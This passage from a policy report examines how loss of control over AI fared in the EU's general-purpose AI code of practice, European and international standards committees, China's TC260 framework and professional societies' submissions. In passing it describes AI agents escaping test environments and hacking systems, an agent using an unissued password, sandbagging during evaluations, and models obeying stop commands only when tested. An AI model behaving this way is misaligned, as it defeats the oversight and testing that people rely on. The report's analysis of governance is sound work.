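The other three specified risks mainly concern people who might use a model to develop a weapon, attack a computer network or manipulate a large population. Loss of control can happen without anyone intending harm, so even thorough testing for misuse does not cover it.

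The code defines loss of control more broadly than this report does. In the hypothetical case of the agent that used an employee's password, staff could readily stop the agent, so they kept control in this report's sense. But they arguably could not *reliably direct* it, so a provider would have reason under the code to treat the episode as evidence about this risk. The broader definition suits a duty to assess risks, because small failures may be the only warning of larger ones.

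The provider must write scenarios of how people could lose control of the model, test for the relevant abilities and tendencies, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The tests must minimise the chance that the model deceives its testers, for instance by deliberately performing badly. The provider then compares the results with risk tiers it has defined, at least one of which the model must not yet have reached. For example, a hypothetical tier might begin where a model can copy itself to an outside server without help in more than one attempt in ten. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider may not go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced that risk.

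Outside evaluators must normally test the model as well. A provider is exempt if the model is similar to one already judged safe, or if the provider has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

The EU has recognized loss of control by naming it, defining it and attaching a duty to it, but companies largely set the test for whether the risk is acceptable. Two developers could choose very different risk tiers and both follow the code, as long as each could justify its choice to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. ALLAI argues that commercial actors should not decide which systemic risks are acceptable. Yew and Judge had warned of this kind of industry control.

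### What ACM and the trade associations asked for

The Europe Technology Policy Committee of ACM, a professional society, asked the European Commission to remove automated AI research from the list of systemic risks. Its *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2024) argued that faster AI development should not count as harmful to European science.

The committee's argument about speed does not address the chairs' worry about unpredictable results. Faster research could certainly benefit European scientists, but if models do much of the work of designing their successors, research may go faster while the people in charge understand the new models less well.

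The committee objected to one way in which people might lose control, so its request would have narrowed the loss-of-control category, not removed it. It also complained that "long horizon planning, forecasting and strategising" was too broad a description of a dangerous ability, because companies routinely use machine learning to forecast demand.

In January 2025 the committee responded to the second draft. By ACM's count, the chairs had adopted eight of its twelve original recommendations, but not this one, which the committee repeated. The chairs had, however, stopped listing automated AI research as a separate risk and added a note that many of the listed abilities have beneficial uses and do not necessarily make a model a systemic risk. The committee's central request failed, because the final code still mentions the autonomous creation of AI models in its definition of loss of control.

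ACM's comments are some evidence against the expectation that professional societies will narrow the agenda least because companies do not fund them. However, the comments show only what one committee wanted. Without a survey of ACM's European members, we cannot tell whether the committee left out a concern that many of them had.

ACT | The App Association, an association of app developers funded largely by Apple, answered the survey on the first draft. In its response, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), ACT asked that the list contain only foreseeable risks "reasonably related to the intended use cases". It said that including "hypothetical or unlikely edge use cases" would serve no public interest. ACT gave much the same answer to questions about the types, nature and sources of systemic risk.

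ACT did not mention loss of control in those answers, but its proposed rule could easily have excluded it, because a general-purpose model has no single intended use and no developer intends a model to resist being shut down. But a risk can be foreseeable without being intended, so someone who thought loss of control foreseeable could accept much of ACT's wording. ACT's position is best classified as an omission combined with a demand for evidence. Elsewhere in the survey, ACT named privacy, security and bias as issues that risk assessments should address. This is close to what the narrowing account predicts, although the proportion account could also explain it, since app developers know more about the uses of models than about models that escape control.

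The survey's format allowed ACT to discuss loss of control. Respondents had only 500 characters for each answer about the risk list, compared with 2,000 for answers about transparency and copyright, but one question asked which risks the chairs should add. They could also upload documents. The draft they were commenting on already included loss of control.

The third draft had already made loss of control one of only four mandatory risks when fifteen digital associations, including Germany's Bitkom and France's Numeum, wrote a joint letter in April 2025. In *A Code of Practice that works for Europe*, they called the draft encouraging but still insufficient, and asked for lighter reporting obligations and more certainty for companies that modify someone else's model. They did not object to the inclusion of loss of control or mention any particular risk from AI. Their silence could not have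 kept the chairs from recognizing loss of control, because the chairs had already put it in the text.

Copyright seems to have mattered more to business than loss of control. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a paper in which BusinessEurope, a federation of national employers' associations, described copyright as the "make or break" chapter. In the same investigation, a representative of an AI governance non-profit said that industry's resistance to external evaluation and risk reduction was nothing compared with its resistance on copyright.

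Trade associations were still complaining in July that the code was burdensome. The Computer & Communications Industry Association's European office called the final version too prescriptive but acknowledged that the chairs had streamlined the safety measures, according to Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Information Technology Industry Council asked for clear guidelines and enough time to comply.

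### Why rights risks became optional

Civil society groups wanted discrimination included alongside loss of control, not in place of it. In its comments on the first draft, ALLAI called the list of risks important but insufficient and proposed seven additions, including environmental damage, job displacement, broad effects on fundamental rights, and loss of human agency and autonomy.

The third draft provoked a much stronger reaction. *Civil society's urgent warning*, a letter to Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen, objected that the chairs had made protections for fundamental rights and children voluntary. Its signatories included CDT Europe, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the children's rights organisation 5Rights. The letter also cited a protest from eight negotiators of the AI Act, seven of them current or former members of the European Parliament. The negotiators thought the draft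 made voluntary what they had agreed should be compulsory.

According to the civil society letter's summary of their explanatory notes, the chairs wanted the change to make compliance as easy as possible by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The letter objects that all but one of these frameworks failed to address human rights meaningfully, and that Google's and Meta's left out bias and discrimination. A code that copied existing practice would favour the risks that leading developers had already chosen to manage.

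The chairs also thought risks to rights arise more clearly in finished products than in the underlying models. The third draft said these risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", such as data protection law. CDT answers that those laws leave gaps. A company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model has duties under the AI Act, but may be unable to correct a bias in the model itself. The EU's law on large online platforms requires risk assessments only from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

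The main legal dispute was over the Act's definition of systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Older and weaker models also discriminate, so the chairs could argue that discrimination is not specific to powerful ones. Loss of control fits the definition more easily, because a model needs considerable ability before it can evade its operators.

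The negotiators argued that the chairs had confused two questions. A model's abilities help determine whether its developer has these duties, but a developer that has them must assess every systemic risk, including those to fundamental rights. The definition partly supports both sides. It includes the words "specific to", but it also mentions negative effects on fundamental rights, and a recital lists harmful bias among the possible risks. CDT adds that discrimination can grow with a model's size, citing research in which larger models were more prejudiced against speakers of African-American English.

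However, the definition does not explain the timing, because it was the same in December, when assessing the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination was mandatory, and in March, when doing so was optional. Corporate Europe Observatory attributes the change to lobbying. It and the German group LobbyControl obtained confidential papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to EU governments, in which both companies asked, in identical words, for this assessment to become optional.

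The sequence fits that explanation, but the investigators did not publish evidence that the papers persuaded the chairs, who may already have found the companies' argument convincing. The papers are still strong evidence that the two companies wanted regulators to pay less attention to a compliance harm.

Model providers also had better access than other participants. The chairs held dedicated workshops with them, and Corporate Europe Observatory reports that 15 US companies made up nearly half of those invited. About 350 other organisations could not attend. In the general meetings, participants submitted questions in advance, voted on which ones to discuss and could not unmute themselves. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Google nevertheless complained to the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers.

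The Commission also hired the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the think tank CEPS to support the AI Office. Insiders told the investigators that these contractors reviewed or summarised written submissions. Wavestone had worked with Microsoft and Google Cloud, Intellera's owner was a partner of several model developers, and CEPS had large technology companies as paying members. An expert on public management said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. Nobody has shown that the summaries left out particular risks.

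The Commission did not answer the investigators' request for comment before they published. Its public account was more favourable. In *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), the Commission said that the drafts reflected the views of about 1,000 stakeholders. It also announced further workshops for providers and governments, and said the chairs planned to invite civil society and companies that use the models. When the final code appeared, the chairs responsible for its safety chapter wrote that they had incorporated feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts, and had faced difficult trade-offs and legal constraints.

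The protests probably had some effect, given what changed between the third draft and the final code. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, said they had secured important provisions on fundamental rights. But Andrews reports that Benifei and other members also complained about last-minute cuts to public transparency and weaker risk assessment provisions. They said most providers had reportedly received the full final draft, while Parliament had not been consulted.

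### Which of the four accounts fits

The narrowing account is wrong about the direction of change in this case. Trade associations focused on regulatory burden, and ACT proposed a rule that might have excluded loss of control, but the risk stayed in every version of the code. ACM tried to remove one part of it and failed. The risk that became less prominent was one that companies supposedly find easy to manage.

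One mechanism from that account did operate, because the chairs deliberately built on what companies were already doing. Members of a broad trade association may already check for bias and data protection, but the few companies that build the most capable models had frameworks for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. ALLAI describes the code as largely formalising such documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Basing duties on existing practice can therefore give priority to catastrophic risks when the regulated companies are frontier developers.

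The third draft fits the reverse pull account quite well. It kept catastrophic risks in the voluntary code but made discrimination optional, as two large developers had asked. But the account also requires that fear of catastrophe caused the change. In the papers that Corporate Europe Observatory describes, companies argued that the code went beyond the Act and would stifle innovation, not that extinction mattered more than discrimination. Civil society groups asked for both kinds of risk to be mandatory, and the final code moved partly in that direction.

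Procedure best explains why loss of control stayed in the code. The risk appeared in the Act's recitals and in international documents that the chairs had to take into account, and it fitted the legal definition. Procedure cannot explain why discrimination moved twice within seven months, so company pressure, and then political pressure from the other side, remain plausible causes. The proportion account has some support, because the chairs weighed how fast and how irreversible a harm would be, which favours including loss of control. But on that account, we would not expect them to make one of the best-documented harms optional.

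The Act already mentioned control when drafting of the code began, so this case is better evidence of how a risk stays on the agenda than of how it gets there. The case also mainly concerns individual companies, since Google, Microsoft and Meta could lobby directly and did not need an association to represent them.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Most leading developers signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused, saying the code would hurt innovation in Europe. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the duty on loss of control, and not the chapters on transparency and copyright.

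The developers' legal duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web (August 2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*.

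The first serious test involves Anthropic and OpenAI, which both signed the code and had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, October 2026, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*). Reuters (December 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month. These are still plans, and a formal investigation would not in itself mean that either company had broken the law.

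The code's categories may affect how officials describe what happened. "Cyber offence" in the code covers enabling large-scale attacks, typically by making them easier for malicious people to carry out. An agent that attacks a system without being asked fits better under loss of control. The Commission can act without settling the label, because the Act's duty covers systemic risks in general. But the category lets officials check specifically whether each company's scenarios, tests and tiers for loss of control had covered an escape of this kind.

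The Next Web also reported that some lawyers argue the companies' tests fall outside the Act. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development of a model before the developer places it on the market. If the agents ran on unreleased models, the companies can say that the duties did not yet apply.

Article 55, however, requires providers to address systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale or use. That wording would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that exception was written for planned field trials, and it is unclear whether it applies to an agent that escaped a closed environment. The exemption is a weaker defence if a company was testing a model it had already released.

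The code expects signatories to manage risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. But it is voluntary and cannot extend the Act to activities that the Act excludes. If the lawyers are right, the EU's duty on loss of control would not apply to some of the internal trials of new models in which developers are most likely to encounter the problem first. ALLAI had raised a similar concern about the final code in 2025, warning that risks from models used only internally could escape through leaks, inadequate safety procedures or badly designed tests.

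Enforcement also depends on staff. In July 2025 the chairs urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They praised the existing staff but warned that urgent deadlines left nobody assigned to follow frontier AI developments.

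## What standards committees include and leave out

The Commission appointed the people who drafted the code of practice, and they published each draft. The process for European standards on high-risk AI systems is less open. Experts from companies, universities and other organisations negotiate these standards in JTC 21, a committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, and its working documents are confidential. JTC 21 could therefore leave out a risk without anyone outside noticing. To judge whether it has left out loss of control, we need to know what the Commission asked it to write and who its members are.

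### Where a risk can drop out

The process starts with the European Commission's request. If the request doesn't cover a risk, the experts have no instruction to deal with it. In December 2022, the Commission circulated its draft *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2022) and asked for comments by 3 January. It adopted the first request in May 2023 and replaced it two years later with its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). The Commission consulted the standards organisations, publicly funded stakeholder groups and the European AI Board, which represents member states.

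JTC 21 then divides the ten requested areas among its projects, and none of them may cover a particular hazard. For example, an agent that logs in with a password nobody gave it raises questions of cybersecurity, robustness and human oversight, and the experts on each project may assume that another project is handling it. To prevent such gaps, the Commission requires every standard to have an annex that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements and lists the requirements it does not cover. Readers can use the annex to see which legal requirements a standard omits, but not whether it omits a hazard that no requirement mentions.

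The experts' own material affects the text from the start. In Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*, Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, explains that drafting often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions. Companies submit their internal policies, and those that already have a policy can shape the standard's framework. If no participant has a procedure for a hazard, someone has to write one from scratch.

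Once a working group agrees on a draft, the national standards bodies collect public comments and vote. A clause that many participants dislike may well be dropped before then, because a draft needs broad support. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC shortened this process for delayed AI standards. They asked a small group of experts to finish six drafts and allowed publication straight after a successful public enquiry, without a separate formal vote. This saves time but leaves fewer chances to add something the drafters missed.

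The European Commission told the European Ombudsman that its reviewers check finished standards against a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Tests should be reproducible, the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and requirements should concern the product, not the company's competence or resources. These conditions are sensible for a document that gives firms legal protection, but they favour hazards that engineers already know how to measure.

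The request similarly requires standards to take account of the state of the art, which the Commission defines as methods that practitioners accept as good practice. This does not necessarily include research "still in an experimental stage". Many tests relevant to loss of control are probably still at that stage, such as those for whether a model deliberately performs badly during evaluation.

Suppose a committee wants a clause requiring a system to stop when an operator tells it to. Engineers send the stop command 300 times, and the system obeys every time. If *p* is the probability that it ignores a command, the upper limit of *p* at 95 percent confidence is the value at which 300 successes in a row would happen only 5 percent of the time:

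(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

The engineers can therefore say the system ignores fewer than about one command in a hundred. They would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that it ignores fewer than one in ten thousand. A committee can write a test like that into a standard. But the calculation assumes the system behaves the same way in use as it did in the trials. A model that recognises a test might obey in the laboratory and not elsewhere, and more trials of the same kind would not reveal this. A clause about a stop button would satisfy the checklist much more easily than one about models that evade their operators.

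After the Commission has published the reference to a standard, member states and the European Parliament can still object that the standard does not fully meet the Act's requirements. The Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference. But the objection has to be based on something the law already requires.

### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory compiled its own list of 143 names. It searched LinkedIn for variants of "JTC21" and added people whom other users' posts clearly described as involved, plus a few from sources such as conference pages.

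| Background | People | Share of those identified |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies account for 55 percent. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European firms and nearly a quarter for US ones. Most European companies had one representative, while Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four. At least two members also worked for DIGITALEUROPE, so the trade association that lobbied on the Act took part in the technical drafting too.

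The count is incomplete. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the number of registered experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, the search missed 57 people, and industry's share, including consultancies, would be between 39 percent (if none of the 57 came from industry) and 68 percent (if all of them did).

Consultants are probably more likely than civil servants to mention their committee role online, because advertising it can win them clients, while civil servants gain little from it. Corporate Europe Observatory, however, saw no reason to assume that some members were more likely than others to do so.

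The Commission has given two different accounts of the membership. In its January 2025 response it acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants" and called this a functional feature of highly technical standards. A year later it told the Ombudsman that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. It based the later account on a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group had launched in March 2025.

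The membership may have changed, or the people who answered may have differed from those who didn't. The treatment of consultants could also explain the whole difference. Moving the 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample out of industry lowers the corporate share to 38 percent and raises everyone else's to 62 percent. The Commission did not say how the questionnaire classified consultants, and the results are on an internal platform closed to outsiders.

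National committees decide how their country votes. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members came from industry, and in the UK, two of 89 came from civil society. These counts don't measure who does the work. An officer on one national AI committee, speaking anonymously, told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people there keep track of the standards and at most five write them.

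Other groups hold some influential positions. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. Small firms are still businesses, but their interests can differ a good deal from Microsoft's. The European consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, and the trade union confederation ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness.

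### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025 that the Commission had not made the process transparent, inclusive and accountable. It wanted the Commission to publish minutes, working documents and the experts' affiliations, and to require consultants to name their clients.

Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry in September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she questioned the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for what CEN and CENELEC produced or how they produced it. She cited a 2016 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice required the Commission to monitor the standards organisations in detail, and a 2024 judgment in which the Court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law.

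In its reply of February 2026, the Commission accepted the duty to monitor. Seven officials were registered as non-voting observers in JTC 21, and a dozen had reviewed all the draft standards in February 2025. They found problems with the standards' technical detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together. But the Commission rejected the idea of applying the rules for its own expert groups to the committee. Those rules require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude companies that provide AI systems and deprive the committee of their expertise.

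On access to documents, the Commission argued that the Court's 2024 judgment applies only once a standard has legal effect. It said that drafts, minutes and agendas are not yet law, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. Anjinho was not fully satisfied, and in April 2026 she wrote to the Commission's president that the Court had not decided whether the public interest might also require disclosure of minutes and lists of participants. In the letter, published as the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked for a meeting to discuss what legal means the Commission had to require more openness.

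The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the summary of her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, was reviewing the substance of their work before approving it, and was working to increase civil society's participation. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make these bodies more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Her office publicised them two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

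The decision concerns the Commission's conduct, so it does not settle whether industry dominates JTC 21. The complaint also was not about which risks the standards leave out.

It is still hard for outsiders to find out what standards committees include and leave out. CEN and CENELEC pointed to a newsletter with about 500 subscribers as one of their extra efforts to inform the public. The December 2025 issue of that newsletter, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), says that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers to their national standards body for details.

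### What members of the committee disagree about

Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standard-setting. Several described companies with employees in more than one national delegation. One anonymous expert recalled people from seven countries voicing very similar opinions, which looked like consensus until it turned out that "they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who had followed the committee's work for the consumer organisation BEUC, had seen experts from different countries who worked for the same company defend each other's comments.

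Sebastian Hallensleben, JTC 21's chair, said that large companies have more resources than non-profit groups, even when those groups mobilise all they can. He added that global companies have an interest in keeping European standards close to international ones, and that many participants prefer best practice to enforceable requirements.

This evidence comes from interviews that a critic of the industry chose to publish, and some of the most striking remarks are anonymous. However, the committee's chair spoke on the record, and the Commission confirmed the substance of the two disputes that interviewees described in most detail.

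The first dispute was about ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how an organisation should manage its AI. According to one expert, US participants and large technology companies pushed hard to use it as the European standard for quality management. A Microsoft employee had edited the international standard and was also the editor of the European one in JTC 21. Other experts objected that ISO/IEC 42001 deals with organisations and their processes, while the Act deals with products. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year before they agreed to go through the international standard line by line and depart from it where necessary. The Commission also concluded that the international standard was unsuitable for the Act.

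The experts also disagreed about the definition of risk. ISO's general guidance on risk management defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and a company's objectives include profit. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Under the ISO definition, a company selling recruitment software could treat a costly correction for bias as a risk to its business and weigh it against the risk to applicants. An expert who sat on both the European and the international committee said nobody had challenged the ISO definition internationally until JTC 21 had to apply it to a law.

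The Commission restated the Act's definition in its 2025 request. In both disputes, the legal mandate limited what companies could obtain. Companies may have gained from the delay, and some interviewees suspected they wanted it, but Corporate Europe Observatory published no evidence of this intention.

Neither dispute was about loss of control. The investigation's examples of what weak standards might permit are discrimination, workplace surveillance and violations of medical privacy. If the critics are right, companies used JTC 21 to seek lighter rules on compliance harms. This differs from the suspicion that companies steer regulators towards such harms, because a company doing that would have less reason to fight the resulting rules.

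### Whether the request explains the silence on loss of control

Even a committee with many AI safety researchers would have received the same request. The request covers only high-risk systems, and only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights that arise from their design "in view of their intended purpose". It does not cover a general-purpose model without a high-risk use or a model that a developer is still testing internally.

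The dates also suggest that the request matters more here than the committee's membership. The Commission drafted the request in December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release, and adopted it in May 2023, a month before Parliament adopted its position on foundation models. At that point there were no legal duties on systemic risk for a standard to support. Industry may have influenced the Commission's request, since the Commission consulted the standards organisations, but that would not be evidence of what the experts later did in JTC 21.

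In 2025, the Commission had a second chance to request standards for general-purpose models. By then the Act contained a chapter on these models, and Article 40 required the Commission to request standards for the duties in that chapter too, "as applicable". The Commission instead kept the scope and technical content of its request the same, and revised it to match the final wording of the Act and extend the deadline.

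The request leaves some room for loss of control, though. One of its ten areas is human oversight, which includes the ability to interrupt a high-risk system. High-risk systems include safety components in electricity supply and road traffic. If such a system stopped following its operators' commands for any reason, people could be hurt. The Act also requires providers to analyse reasonably foreseeable risks. Experts could therefore have argued for testing whether a system works around a stop command, at least where an accepted test exists.

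The Commission also expects CEN and CENELEC to report promptly if they think the scope of the request should change. A committee more worried about loss of control could have asked for a wider scope, although the Commission could have refused.

So the claim that a balanced committee would have had no mandate is correct for general-purpose models as such but too strong for systems in high-risk uses, where the membership could have made a difference. To find out whether it did, a researcher would need to know whether anyone proposed a clause on systems that evade interruption, and who opposed it. The drafts, comments and minutes might show this, but the Commission says it must withhold them.

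### Delays and the current timetable

In September 2024, CEN and CENELEC told the Commission that the work was significantly delayed. The replacement request of 23 June 2025 set a new deadline of 31 August, ten weeks later, and the committee missed that deadline too.

EN 18286 was the first of the standards to gain legal effect, in October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). iTeh's catalogue entry for the amended request, *M/613*, lists six standards. The request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission may have to extend it again if the remaining standards are late.

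EU legislators have postponed the duties that the standards support. According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), companies now have until 2 December 2027 to comply for high-risk systems in listed uses such as hiring, 16 months later than planned. For high-risk systems that form part of products such as machinery, they have until August 2028. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), also shows the Act taking full effect in 2028.

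The postponement did not affect the duties on systemic risk, which the Commission can already enforce. The slow work on standards has therefore delayed protection against discrimination and unsafe products more than protection against loss of control. We would expect the opposite if these standards gave compliance harms an advantage.

### What "control" means in ISO/IEC TS 8200

Other standards bodies, including IEEE in its ethics guidance, have written about control directly. The most technical example is ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 specification on the controllability of automated AI systems. It comes from SC 42, the joint AI committee of the international standards organisations ISO and IEC. People who knew both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that large technology companies dominate SC 42 even more than JTC 21. A vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42 at the time,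 and employees of companies such as Fujitsu and NVIDIA led some of its working groups. That SC 42 still produced the specification suggests that corporate dominance alone does not keep control off the agenda.

The specification builds on an international vocabulary that defines controllability as a property that allows a human or another external agent to intervene in a system's functioning. To intervene, an operator must be able to observe the system's state. The system must then be able to move from one state to another, and control must pass to the operator without a dangerous interval. Developers have to consider the cost of the transfer, how to deal with uncertainty during it, and how to verify that it works.

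A driverless truck travelling at 25 metres per second covers 200 metres in the eight seconds its remote operator might need to understand the situation and take over. Its designers must either ensure that it can drive safely for that distance after it alerts the operator or make it stop by itself. Engineers can test repeatedly whether the truck does this, which makes the requirement suitable for a standard.

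The specification also covers systems that are out of control, meaning they can no longer receive or carry out instructions. The causes it addresses are mainly technical, such as a broken connection or a defect. A system that receives and understands an instruction but avoids carrying it out is a different problem. Better communication links would not solve it, though being able to observe what the system is doing might help.

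The ISO definition also allows control by "another external agent", so a program may count as controllable if a second program can stop it, even when no person could react in time. If both programs failed in the same way, people would lose control of a system that had met the definition. TS 8200 is therefore only a partial counterexample to the idea that industry-dominated committees ignore control, because it treats control as something a well-built machine hands over on request. It is also voluntary and creates no legal duty to address the risk.

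### Loss of control in China's TC260 framework

In September 2024, TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework explicitly warned that AI might one day acquire outside resources on its own, replicate itself, seek power and try to take control from people. This warning came at the end of a long list of risks that included bias, privacy, unreliable output and cyberattacks.

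The second version, from September 2025, gives loss of control more prominence. One of the framework's basic principles now includes preventing it, alongside trustworthy use. The framework links loss of control to threats to human survival and development, and calls for AI to remain under human control. It recommends that people keep the final say over decisions and that operators have emergency mechanisms for cutting off a system.

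| Document | What control means | How people could lose it | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on human oversight | People can understand, override and interrupt a high-risk system | The operator cannot understand the system or stop it in time | Binding for high-risk systems once the postponed duties apply |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | A person or another agent can intervene and take over | The system cannot receive or carry out instructions | Voluntary |
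| TC260 framework, 2025 version | Humans keep ultimate authority over AI | AI gains resources and power and escapes human direction | Guidance without penalties of its own |

The two versions show that a standards committee can discuss catastrophic loss of control and discrimination in the same document. But they are weak evidence about what a private standards body would do on its own initiative, because TC260 works under the guidance of China's internet regulator, and a state cybersecurity centre organised the drafting of the second version with research institutes and companies. The government's priorities may explain the warning, just as the Commission's request may explain JTC 21's silence. Both cases fit the procedure account.

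The framework names and describes the risk and recommends measures, but it does not set a level of autonomy at which a developer must stop or a test that a model must pass. Although TS 8200 has nothing comparable to the framework's warning about AI seizing power, it gives engineers more to test.

### Standards for general-purpose models

A European standard for the most capable models would be a better test of the narrowing account than anything JTC 21 has been asked to write under the 2025 request. Under Article 55 of the Act, developers may rely on the code of practice to show that they meet their systemic-risk duties until a harmonised standard is published.

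If the Commission gave this work to JTC 21, the limits of the earlier request would no longer explain an omission. The experts would have to decide whether every developer must still assess loss of control, and how to turn the code's scenarios and risk tiers into requirements that satisfy the checklist. Even if they kept the risk, they could weaken the standard's coverage of it by specifying only what is easy to reproduce, such as the response to a stop command.

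The code would at least give them a starting text that includes loss of control. A participant from a non-profit organisation told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would come before the harmonised standards and that they expected it to "set the tone" for general-purpose AI. Researchers could then compare the standard with the code clause by clause, which would give them a clearer baseline than they have for the high-risk standards.

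## What professional societies tell governments

Most societies of engineers, computer scientists and lawyers say as little about loss of control as trade associations and standards committees do. Company interests may not fully explain this silence, because individual practitioners pay a professional society's dues and it has no member companies to protect. The societies mostly ask governments for better documentation, less bias and remedies for people whom an AI system has harmed. Two societies did take up loss of control. BCS, the British institute for computing, publicly denied in 2023 that AI threatens humanity's existence. IEEE gave the safety of very advanced AI its own chapter in a 2016 ethics document and dropped the chapter three years later.

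### How a society reaches a position

A small group of volunteers usually writes what a society tells a government. In March 2022, ACM had more than 50,000 members in the United States, and the committee that represents it there had a little over 160 members, according to the ACM U.S. Technology Policy Committee's *Comments in Response to RFI* (2022).

IEEE-USA, the American arm of IEEE, has a committee of members with experience in AI, and a board adopts its positions. IEEE's *Related Initiatives & Committees* calls those positions "a consensus viewpoint of IEEE's U.S.-based membership". In a statement on online platforms, IEEE-USA claimed only that its text was "the considered judgment of a group of U.S. IEEE members with expertise", which fits the committee-and-board procedure better.

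This way of working favours familiar subjects. People tend to volunteer for a policy committee because they already work on something it covers, such as privacy or software testing. They write about what they can defend as experts, because officials listen to them for their expertise. A board of engineers has little reason to object to a paragraph on the origin of training data, but is more likely to argue over one on models that evade their operators, because AI researchers themselves disagree about that subject. According to the narrowing account, trade associations will avoid subjects that divide their members, and a professional society can do the same without a commercial motive.

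Comment deadlines add to the effect. IEEE-USA's adopted positions guide its comment letters to government agencies, and the public had 37 days to comment on the US AI Action Plan (Federal Register, 2025). A society with no position on loss of control would have had to agree on one within those 37 days.

### Submissions on redress, records and disclosure

In its response on the Action Plan, ACM's US committee centred its recommendations on redress for people harmed by AI. Carvão and colleagues quote its request for documentation of data, algorithms and decisions so that "users and oversight bodies can trace how outcomes are reached". Someone refused a loan could use such records to find out why, and redress could get the refusal overturned.

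The same records would help investigators reconstruct how an AI agent got around a restriction. Redress is less useful in such cases because it comes after the harm and requires somebody who can still change the outcome, so it doesn't help with a system that nobody can stop.

The committee asked for redress and documentation even though officials wanted to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering companies. It could equally have asked for tests of whether people can stop a model, so the wording of the request doesn't explain the committee's choice.

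ACM's European committee asked the European Commission to stop listing automated AI research as a systemic risk. ACM's more general principles would have supported keeping it on the list. Its 2018 code of ethics tells members that if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, they should reassess those risks frequently or not deploy the system. In June 2023, its policy council added that no high-risk AI system should operate without adequate safeguards, including a human in the loop.

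Carvão and colleagues also read IEEE's response to the same request but quote nothing from it. In a separate position on AI governance, IEEE-USA warned that large language models can produce logical and mathematical errors, impossible images and hurtful biases. It wanted the government to better understand where the data in AI systems come from, called for guardrails before and after deployment, and made recommendations about workforce training. Such guardrails could cover loss of control, but IEEE-USA justified them by citing inaccuracy and bias.

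Other expert bodies also stayed close to their own work. The Institute of Internal Auditors, whose members check whether organisations follow their own rules, asked for clear and measured safeguards and stressed governance in *IIA Makes Recommendations on Development of Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025). The Computing Research Association's *CRA Response to the AI Action Plan RFI* (2025) gave priority to continued federal research funding. The association is a borderline professional society, because its members are university departments and laboratories, but its request shows that a body can have material interests without representing companies.

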